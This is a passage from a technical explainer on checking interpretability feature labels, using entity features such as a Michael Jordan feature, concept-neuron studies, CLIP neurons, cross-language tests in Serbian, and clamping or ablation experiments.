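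Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of whatever had produced a response, mixed with pictures of other things. They counted a response only if the unit fired at least twice and exceeded its resting rate by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

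One unit responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and to none of the other 80 pictures the patient saw. It fired about five times per Aniston picture and was almost silent otherwise. The researchers scored each unit by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of the person produces more firing than a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting as half. Chance performance gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The Aniston unit scored 1.00, and the median for the 51 units was 0.94.

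The same measure would work for a feature and a contrast set, and it needs no activation cut-off. But the score depends heavily on the other pictures or texts. For example, it's much easier to score 1.00 against spiders and strangers than against Aniston's co-stars.

A unit in another patient responded to the actress Halle Berry, and it passed a version of the baseball test. It responded to pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman, a role she had played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that weren't of Berry. It also responded to a drawing of her and to her written name, and no visual detail of her face or costume could explain the response to her name.

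The Aniston unit is harder to label. It didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with her then husband, Brad Pitt, so "Jennifer Aniston" is too broad a label. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the unit also responded to a picture that showed Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, but not Aniston, so the label is also too narrow.

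Several other cells turned out to respond to related things:

| Cell's first or strongest response | It also responded to |
|---|---|
| Luke Skywalker | Yoda |
| Oprah Winfrey | Whoopi Goldberg, more weakly |
| The Tower of Pisa | the Eiffel Tower |
| A spider | a snake |

Medical Xpress (2013) reported the Skywalker case, *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the Winfrey case, and *A theory of the brain* lists the last two without ranking the responses. Quian Quiroga's group argued that a small set of neurons represents each concept, and that related concepts share some neurons. They thought the brain could store associations through this overlap. If so, the response to Yoda isn't an error, and a label that mentions only Luke Skywalker leaves out part of what the cell responds to.

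If a feature responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda, the labels "Luke Skywalker and Yoda", "Jedi" and "*Star Wars*" all fit. Testing it on a picture of Han Solo, who is in *Star Wars* but isn't a Jedi, would help to decide between them.

### What the patient thinks the picture shows

One unit seemed to respond to two buildings, the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted them as a single landmark. If they had not asked the patient, they might have labelled the unit "white modern buildings".

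Language models can misidentify things too. If a model doesn't link "His Airness" to Jordan, researchers shouldn't expect a Jordan feature to fire on the nickname. Before counting a miss, they should ask the model who the text is about.

A neuron's response can also depend on what the patient is doing. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept neurons (the usual name for cells like the Halle Berry one). They found that 33 responded to pictures of other things when the patient had to compare those things with the neuron's preferred concept, but not otherwise. Something similar could happen with a sentence such as "Pippen was the second-best player on his team". It implies a comparison with Jordan, so a feature that does represent Jordan might fire on it. The texts about Pippen should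 therefore include some that have nothing to do with Jordan, such as one about Pippen's childhood.

A response to a single picture of someone also isn't enough to show that a cell represents that person. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that of 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, only 86 also responded to the matching written name. However, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* notes that researchers could use the firing of such neurons to identify the person in a picture, but generally not the particular picture of that person. This suggests that the person affected the firing of the cells in that analysis much more than the details of the picture did.

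### Why a hundred pictures are too few

A cell that responds to only one person in a set of a hundred pictures may well respond to many things nobody tested. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave this as one reason not to claim that a single neuron represents a single person. Their other reasons were that some units responded to more than one person, and that they would have been remarkably lucky to find the only thing each cell responds to in such a short time.

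If each cell responded to only one thing, finding its trigger would take a lot of luck. Suppose a person recognises 20,000 things. With 94 randomly chosen pictures, the chance of including a given cell's trigger is about 0.5%, so an average session, with 47 units, would have about a one in five chance of finding even one responsive cell. The researchers found 132 in 21 sessions. They didn't choose the pictures at random, since they used famous people and asked patients about their interests, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

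In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many things a cell responds to. They began with the share a of all familiar things that activate it. If the cell sees S pictures and responds to s of them, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a as

f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

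where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1%. A cell devoted to one of 20,000 things would have a value of 0.005%, which 100 pictures are far too few to establish.

This formula treats each cell separately, so it leaves out the many cells recorded at the same time that responded to nothing. Waydo and colleagues therefore extended it to all the cells in a session. They applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions, averaging 42 units and 88 pictures each, and their best estimate of a was 0.54%. They assumed that a typical adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things. Multiplying by 0.54% gives 54 to 162 things per cell, which they rounded to between 50 and 150.

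If a cell responds to 100 things out of 20,000 and is shown 90 random pictures, the chance that it responds to none is about 64%, to exactly one about 29%, and to more than one about 7%. About four in five of the cells like this that respond at all would therefore appear to have a single trigger.

The estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell depends on how a response is defined. With a looser definition, the average value of a rises to 1.2%, which would more than double the estimate. Waydo and colleagues nevertheless thought their figures should be read as an upper bound, because many neurons near an electrode never fire during a session, so they aren't counted, and because familiar celebrities may produce more responses than other things would.

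They also assumed that every cell responds to the same share of things. In that case, a typical session would have had about 16 responsive units. The average was about eight, but those eight responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted for 16. Some cells are probably much more selective than others, so an average of 50 to 150 things per cell doesn't rule out a few cells that respond to only one or two.

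Waydo and colleagues raised another possibility, that the cells signal how familiar or recent something is instead of what it is. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things that this memory system is currently tracking.

*Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) takes the same side as Waydo and colleagues. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that represents only one person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disagreed in a Discover article (2009), arguing that a neuron dedicated to one person could still respond to related people, as long as those responses stayed below the level needed to identify someone. The weaker response to Whoopi Goldberg fits his view and the idea of overlapping groups of neurons equally well. This dispute resembles the one over the Golden Gate Bridge feature, where the label fits the strongest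 activations but not the typical ones.

### Testing thousands of names

A hand-written contrast set has the same weakness as a hundred pictures, since it can catch only the confusions that its author thought of. If a feature doesn't fire on any of n randomly chosen names, the largest share of names that could plausibly activate it (at 95% confidence) is about 3/n. For a model that knows 30,000 people, this gives:

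| Random names tested, none of which activate the feature | Largest plausible share | Names that could still activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 |

A computer can quickly run 10,000 names through a model, whereas a patient can look at pictures for only about half an hour. The researcher should use names the model learned in training, because any other name might fail to activate a feature for reasons unrelated to the person.

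A test needs hand-picked names as well as random ones. A random sample of 1,000 people out of 30,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including Scottie Pippen, who is one of the people most likely to activate a feature named after Michael Jordan.

### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They studied individual neurons because researchers were not yet using SAEs for this purpose. Some neurons responded to a particular person in photographs, in drawings and in images of the person's written name.

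"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" looks most closely at a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, sorted them by hand into categories, and plotted how common each category was at each activation level. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also responded to "Make America Great Again" hats and, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

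This resembles the specificity test described earlier, but a judge who only marks each image as right or wrong loses useful information about what the images show. If the weaker images are mostly of Pence and Bannon, the label could be broadened to "Trump and his associates", but if they are mostly of unrelated men in suits, the broader label should be about clothing.

Goh and colleagues then compared the neuron's responses to 11 people, including Pence, Bannon, Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Steve Jobs and Nelson Mandela. They searched for images of each person "giving a speech at a microphone", removed any that didn't show the face clearly, and took the median activation for each. Using the same setting made it less likely that rallies or flags would explain the differences. The neuron's response seemed to follow how closely people associate each person with Trump. Goh and colleagues likened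 a person neuron to a landscape of associations, with the named person as the tallest peak.

The model also seems to use the weaker responses. Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and Goh and colleagues thought the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence was part of how the model represents Pence. They found no neuron specifically for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for *Friends* fires for her. Someone who tested that neuron only on pictures of Aniston and of people outside the series could easily have named it after her.

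The Trump neuron's lowest values, well below zero, were for musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, civil rights leaders such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. In an SAE feature, the ReLU turns every negative value into zero, but a researcher can still read w·x + b before the ReLU is applied. If this value for a Jordan feature is −0.2 for Pippen and −6 for a recipe, the feature's output is zero for both, but the Pippen value is close enough to zero that a slightly different sentence about him might activate the feature.

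Goh and colleagues also credit team member Nick Cammarata with discovering that some neurons change distinctly between medium and strong activations. For such a neuron, it may make sense to use a person's name above the change and a broader label below it. If activity instead declines gradually from the person to associates to strangers, any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

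The possibility Waydo and colleagues raised about familiarity has a counterpart in language models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found SAE features that fire on names a model recognises, whoever or whatever the names refer to, and others that fire on names it doesn't. They worked mainly with two of Google's Gemma 2 models and reproduced the findings on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

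They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the models on facts about each one. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded anything in between. For each feature they then calculated

separation score = share of known entities on which it fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

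using the last token of each name. They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four scores. For example, a feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on cities would get 0.1. A high rank therefore meant that a feature distinguished known from unknown names in every category. They also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

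The best known-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model fired on "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "Yellow Submarine". The best unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan", on an invented player called Wilson Brown, and on "Turquoise Submarine". Features that worked across all four entity categories were mostly in the model's middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity features fired on more of these songs and the known-entity features on fewer. The division into known and unknown is still approximate, because a model can produce a correct fact about someone without having learned about them.

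A researcher could easily mistake a known-entity feature for a Jordan feature. Suppose the researcher lists the features active at the end of the prompt "Michael Jordan", then tries "Michael Joordan" and a few invented names for comparison. A known-entity feature fires on the real name and none of the others, as a Jordan feature would. Invented names are therefore a poor choice for the only comparison. Madonna or San Francisco would expose the mistake, because a known-entity feature would fire on them too.

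The known-entity features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are of this kind. They suppressed the model's "can't answer" features on the question about Jordan's sport. When the researchers asked about an invented person instead, the "can't answer" features stayed active. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the Gemma features as corresponding to the ones in Claude. Ferrando and colleagues also showed that changing the features' activity affects whether a model answers or declines.

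Jordan's name would be the wrong label for these known-entity features, because the contrast set shows that they respond to thousands of other people in the same way. They can look like Jordan features in two of the three senses discussed at the start, since they are active on text about him and help determine what the model writes about him.

### When to expect a feature for one person

For many people, there may be no dedicated feature to find. The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found for their largest SAE is a case of a more general rule. In all three of their SAEs, a concept had an even chance of its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

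| Features in the SAE | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | slightly under 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | slightly under 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | about 12 million | slightly under 1 in 12 million tokens |

When the researchers divided out the number of live features, the results for all three SAEs fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. They tentatively suggested a link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is often about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE with N live features learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as the rule requires.

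The rule helps researchers judge a proposed entity label before testing it. If a feature fires strongly on the name of a basketball player who appears far less often than the threshold, the feature is more likely to represent his team, his surname or basketball players in general than the player himself. A dedicated feature is much more plausible for someone as famous as Jordan.

But Templeton and colleagues derived the rule from four categories that didn't include people. They used 100 to 200 concepts in each category and chose ones named by a single unambiguous word. It's harder to estimate how often a person is mentioned, because people share names and many references to a person don't use the name.

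Their test for whether a concept had a feature was also fairly lenient. They ran a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature fires on. A feature for Feynman's lectures alone could therefore have counted, although it would not fire on most other text about him. But they would have overlooked a Feynman feature that ranked sixth.

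The 4-million-feature SAE has features labelled Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln and Amelia Earhart. These are described as active on descriptions of the people and on "relevant historical context", so they may also respond to related people and topics, as Goh and colleagues saw with Trump. A contrast set for the Thatcher feature should include other British prime ministers of the period, and texts about 1980s Britain that don't mention her.

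Feynman was also the borderline case mentioned earlier. An explanation that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely counted, and one that said "such as Richard Feynman" did not. "Especially" presents him as the strongest case of a wider group rather than only an example of it. But a language model chose those words after reading a few passages, and it might have chosen differently after reading others.

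A contrast set can put numbers on the difference. The researcher tests the feature on Feynman and on 20 other physicists of his generation, using the same sentences for each. These activation levels are invented:

| Feynman | Average of the other physicists | Label the numbers support |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | mid-20th-century physicists |
| 8 | 2 | mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman |
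| 8 | 0 | Richard Feynman, if he also passes the other tests |

One high score could be missed if only the average is checked. If 19 of the physicists score 0 and Julian Schwinger, who shared the Nobel Prize with Feynman, scores 8, the average is only 0.4, but the feature isn't only about Feynman. It might represent that prize or the work that won it, and the next name to try would be Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, the third winner.

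## Testing other languages, text sources and images

A contrast set changes who a text is about and keeps everything else as constant as possible. Researchers can also keep the person the same and change the text, for instance by translating a match report or replacing it with a photograph. Every label is based on a particular body of text, so if a researcher finds a "Michael Jordan" feature by reading English web pages, the evidence supports the label only for that kind of text. The researcher would need to test separately whether the feature also responds to Jordan in a novel, in Serbian or in a picture.

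### One neuron, three patterns

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how wrong such a guess can be. BERT is an older Google language model, and the version they used represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They picked one of these numbers, which they called neuron 221, and read the sentences where it was highest. The pattern depended on where the sentences came from:

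| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes something out of a bag or pocket |

The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from these three collections and a second sample from Wikipedia. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten and noted any pattern. Some sets held the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or one of 33 random directions. Another 29 sets held random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

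Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. Top examples therefore look meaningful even when there is no reason to think the model uses the direction. The patterns also changed between collections, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could tell from a sentence's 768 numbers which collection it came from, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ in kind between collections.

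Another explanation for the illusion is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The ten sentences furthest along a direction are often close neighbours, so they resemble one another whatever the direction represents. The researchers scored how closely the distances among top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. Sets with a pattern averaged 0.026, and sets without one averaged 0.010. Both scores are very low on a scale that runs to 1, so this probably explains only part of the illusion.

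The annotators themselves were the third cause. The most cautious found 0.56 patterns per direction and the most generous 1.6.

A narrow collection is the biggest danger for entity labels. Suppose a feature fires on the word "Jordan", whatever it refers to. In basketball news, the label "Michael Jordan" will fit every activation, strong or weak. In news from the Middle East, the label will name the country, and in a collection of hymns it will name the river. Reading more examples from the same collection, or testing on harder negatives from it, won't reveal the mistake if the collection never uses the word in another sense.

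Merging several collections before picking top examples may not help either. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences in each pair of collections, and only 38% overlapped. In the other 62%, one collection would have supplied the whole top ten of a merged pair. It is safer to write a label from each collection without looking at the others, then test each label on the other collections' passages.

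Some directions did behave consistently. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though almost none would by chance.

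SAE features may be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A neuron has some value on every sentence, so there are always ten top-scoring sentences to read. An SAE feature is at zero on nearly all text, and a true Jordan feature should stay at zero throughout a collection that never mentions him. But SAE features don't always carry over between datasets. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in a Gemma 2 model that track whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently from one set of questions to another.

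### Changing one thing at a time

When a feature does not fire on a new text, the researcher needs to know which difference in the text was responsible. Templeton and colleagues tested well for this with their code error feature. They first saw it fire on a Python function with a misspelled variable, "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on typing errors in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It fired on correctly spelled code that divided by zero, so it was not limited to typos in code. Each test ruled out one label, which left "code error". They did not claim that the feature covers every kind of code error, and suspected that other features cover other kinds.

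The same approach works for a person. The researcher starts with an English match report that names Michael Jordan and makes one change at a time:

| What changes | New text | What silence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase that keeps his name | The feature depends on particular phrases |
| Genre | A business article about him | It is limited to sports writing |
| Language | A Spanish translation, which spells his name the same way | It is limited to English |
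| Alphabet | A Serbian translation in Latin letters, then in Cyrillic | It depends on how the text is spelled |
| Medium | A photograph of him without a caption | It is limited to text |

Every change needs a control. If the feature fires on the Serbian report about Jordan, it may be responding to the language, so it should also be tested on a Serbian report about Scottie Pippen and a Serbian recipe. The English paraphrases provide a baseline for misses. If the feature misses 10% of them, missing 12% of Spanish translations is little evidence that it works worse in Spanish.

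These changes also alter other aspects of the input. A business article will mention different facts, and a translation changes the words, their order and the number of tokens as well as the language.

### Why Serbian is a good control

With Serbian text, a tester can change the alphabet and nothing else. According to *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (2023), Serbian is the only European language that formally has two alphabets and whose speakers use both. A computer can convert Serbian Cyrillic to Latin letters by fixed rules without losing anything, so both versions have the same words, grammar and meaning. But they share no tokens in Google's Gemma models, according to Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), so the models receive very different input. If a feature fires on only one version, a difference in meaning can't be the reason.

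Serbian also helps test a Jordan feature because it spells foreign names by sound. The player is "Majkl Džordan" in Latin letters and "Мајкл Џордан" in Cyrillic, while the country is "Jordan" or "Јордан". In Serbian written with Latin letters, a feature for the string "Jordan" should fire on the country but not the player.

With 30 sentences, Karne measured how far the sets of active features overlapped:

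overlap = number of features active on both texts ÷ number active on at least one

The same sentence in the two alphabets had an average overlap of 0.58, and unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets had 0.28. A larger study by the same author, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), used 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides. Professional translators had produced the Russian and Serbian versions, Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Averaged over all layers of Gemma 3 27B, the overlaps were:

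| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Alphabet | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

In a middle layer, about 22 features are active on an average text. If two texts each have 22 active features, an overlap of 0.73 means that they share 18 or 19, 0.39 means about 12, and 0.13 means about five. Many features therefore seem to respond to the same meaning in different languages.

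Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, got a seemingly opposite result to Karne's. When they converted Hindi and other languages to Latin letters, the converted text shared almost none of its "language-associated" neurons and features with the original. But they had selected units that respond mainly to one language, and such units are likely to depend on how the language looks. Karne adds that models rarely see text romanised in this way, whereas Serbians write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. If a feature is correctly labelled as representing a person, it should follow meaning, so Karne's experiment is more relevant.

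### Do the labels carry over?

Overlap describes whole sets of features, so Karne then tested features one at a time. The test covered features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and whose label on Neuronpedia named a subject rather than a spelling or a language. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which it did not, for labels written by Claude Sonnet:

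| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between the two alphabets is negligible at layer 16, but by layer 53 the features miss Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Labels by Google's Gemini Flash Lite gave almost the same ratio, and smaller Gemma models showed the same trend. Karne suggests the cause is how much of each kind of text the model saw in training. English makes up 40–45% of pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian 6–7% and Serbian under 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Serbian use at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. These shares fit the order of the miss rates, but Karne did not vary the training data.

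The comparison with English and Russian is somewhat biased against Serbian, because the test included only features that fired in English and Russian. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. This selection doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet, so the comparison between alphabets is sounder.

The study also checked features only at the last token of each sentence. This may be reasonable for a topic like tourism, but a feature for a person might fire on the name and then stop. Anyone testing an entity label should therefore check every token from the name onward.

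Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that the label was often too narrow. A miss seems to show that the label is too broad, because the feature didn't fire on text assumed to fit it. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 55 of the 60 cases, but the labelled concept was clearly present in only 25 of the missed sentences, partly present in ten and absent from the other 25 (42%). In those last 25 cases, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence unrelated to its label, but not on the Serbian version. The label had therefore already failed in English, because it was too narrow to cover what the feature was responding to.

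In one of Karne's published examples, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. A label such as "crises" might have covered that sentence.

The 42% is a share of misses, not of all activations, so it doesn't measure how often labels are too narrow. With 60 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%. Karne was the only judge and could see which alphabet each feature had missed. The labels also describe subjects, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders", rather than single people. Names might carry over better because they are distinctive, or worse because their spelling changes.

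### The bridge in other languages and in pictures

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best-known example of an entity feature that carries over to other languages. It was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Templeton and colleagues had removed any English in brackets, because Wikipedia often gives a foreign name in its original form and the feature could have fired on that alone.

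The feature cannot be recognising only the English spelling, because it also fires on the Greek and Russian sentences. The Greek version spells out the sound of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters, while the Russian version translates the name, using the ordinary words for "golden" and "gates".

But the sentences are all definitions. The Russian and Greek ones also mention San Francisco, so a feature for San Francisco landmarks might have done well too. A stricter test would add the opening sentences about Alcatraz and the Brooklyn Bridge in the same languages, along with passing mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in novels and forum posts. Ranking first among features also doesn't show that the feature was as active in Korean as in English.

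A handful of languages can't establish a general rule, either. A feature that passed in six randomly chosen languages could still fail in up to 39% of languages (at 95% confidence). The languages Templeton and colleagues used were probably easier than a random sample, because languages with large Wikipedias tend to have plenty of training text. Karne's results suggest looking for failures in text the model has seen little of.

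The feature's response to images of the bridge is more surprising than its response to translations, because Anthropic trained the SAE only on activations from text. Claude 3 Sonnet must represent a picture of the bridge and a sentence about it with vectors that point partly in the same direction. The three other features that Templeton and colleagues studied most closely also fired on relevant images.

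A few pictures that activate a feature show that it can respond to images, but not how often it does, or how often it responds to the wrong ones. A photograph of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge would be a good test of a Golden Gate Bridge feature, since people often mistake that red suspension bridge for the Golden Gate. A researcher could also try a drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge, a photograph of San Francisco without the bridge, and an image of the bridge's written name. If the feature responds to the written name but not to photographs of the bridge, it may be responding only to text.

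### Is it the label or the model?

As with nicknames, a feature's failure to activate on "Мајкл Џордан" counts against the label only if the model can identify him from that spelling. To check, the researcher can prompt the model to name the person the passage is about. The prompt shouldn't mention basketball, which would give the answer away.

| | Model identifies Jordan | Model does not identify Jordan |
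|---|---|---|
| Feature active | The label holds for this text | The feature may be responding to something else, such as basketball |
| Feature silent | The label is too broad, or the feature is unreliable | The passage is not a fair test |

These invented figures show how the check changes the result:

| | English | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Passages about Jordan | 100 | 100 |
| Feature active | 88 | 55 |
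| Model identifies Jordan | 98 | 80 |
| Feature active, when the model identifies him | 88 (90%) | 52 (65%) |

Sensitivity falls by 33 percentage points from English to Serbian across all passages, and by 25 points across only those where the model could identify Jordan. The model's weaker Serbian explains a little of the drop, and a flaw in the label "Michael Jordan" explains the rest. Karne's study measured which features fired but didn't test Gemma's comprehension of each sentence, so its miss rates probably include misses from both causes.

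Asking the model is an imperfect check because its answer depends on all its layers, while the feature belongs to one. The model may identify Jordan only in a later layer. A researcher can test the feature's own layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained on that layer's raw activation vectors, here to separate passages about Jordan from similar passages about other players. If the probe identifies Jordan in Serbian passages it wasn't trained on and the feature doesn't activate on them, the layer contains the information but the feature doesn't capture it.

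The researcher should train this probe on Serbian passages, because a probe trained only on English could fail in Serbian for the same reasons as the feature. Heindrich and colleagues found that probes' results varied a lot on unfamiliar datasets. Even so, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on raw activations often did better than classifiers trained on SAE features when both were tested on eight altered datasets. Three of these changed the language, and three changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

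Some features had little to do with the task, which was part of the problem. For one dataset, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and was then tested in a different language. Its eight features included one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another about scientific experiments. A classifier using only the living-room feature, the most relevant one, had an area under the ROC curve 0.024 higher than the classifier using all eight. A single well-chosen feature can therefore work better in a new language than a larger group that includes accidental matches.

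If the model recognises Jordan while his feature is inactive, other features are presumably representing him. Verma and colleagues found that larger models understood romanised text better but still had largely separate language-associated units for it, so a model may understand a text in two scripts without using the same internal features for both. The next step is to list the features that fire on the Serbian passages about Jordan but not on those about Pippen. If one of them fires reliably on "Мајкл Џордан", the SAE has two Jordan features, and the original should be called "Michael Jordan in English text", or be labelled with whichever languages it has been shown to work in.

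## Testing the causal effect

The tests so far all change the text and measure how active the feature becomes. They provide almost no evidence about d, the direction that an active feature adds to the model's activation vector. A Jordan feature could fire on Jordan in every language and still have no effect on what the model writes about him. To check, a researcher keeps the text the same, changes how active the feature is and compares the outputs.

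### Clamping and ablation

Suppose a Jordan feature has an activity of 7 on the last token of "Michael Jordan". To clamp it to some other value v, the researcher runs the text through the model as far as the SAE's layer, calculates the feature's activity f(x), and replaces the activation vector x with

x′ = x + (v − f(x))d

The remaining layers then run on x′. With v = 9, the researcher adds 2d to the vector. With v = 0, the researcher subtracts 7d, which removes the feature's contribution. Researchers call this ablation. Neither edit changes the other features' contributions to the vector or the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

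Ablation shows whether the model relied on the feature for a particular answer, so it is informative only where the feature is already active. Clamping the feature to a higher value shows what it does on a text that would not otherwise activate it. Roughly, ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an effect, and clamping tests whether it is sufficient.

Templeton and colleagues ablated a feature for another basketball player, Kobe Bryant. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn, one token position at a time. They measured how much less likely this made "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effects were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. When the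 sentence asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

These features would not have stood out by activity alone. On the first sentence, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Of the ten most active features, only three were among the ten with the largest effects.

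Ablating features one by one is slow, because each requires another run of the model. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, is

effect ≈ f(x) × (g·d)

where g is the gradient, a list of how quickly the preference for "Sacramento" changes as each number in x changes. The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects, and eight of the ten features with the highest estimates were also among the ten with the largest effects. A researcher can therefore use attribution to make a shortlist and ablation to check it.

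Templeton and colleagues described the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked. With other wrong answers, the method sometimes picked out features broadly related to trivia questions or places. Both test sentences are about Bryant, so they can't show whether the feature matters just as much for questions about other Lakers.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

In the best-known clamping experiment, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

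This is good evidence that the feature's direction d carries information about the bridge. The researchers chose the label using only texts that activate the feature, then changed the feature in a conversation where it was inactive. The result could easily have contradicted the label, as it did for the "primary" feature that made Gemma repeat "school".

Setting a feature to ten times its maximum activation shows little about the effects of weak activations, because it tests one extreme value that no ordinary text produces. Consider the invented Jordan feature, whose activations ranged from 0 to 9 and averaged 0.5 in the lowest bin. Ten times its maximum would be 90, which is 180 times that average. A feature's effects also need not be proportional to its activation. Suppose a unit in a later layer has activity ReLU(a − 5), where a is the activity of the Jordan feature. The unit is at 85 when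 a is 90, at 2 when a is 7 and at zero when a is 0.5. Testing only the value 90 would not show what the feature does in the lowest bin, where 90% of its activations fall.

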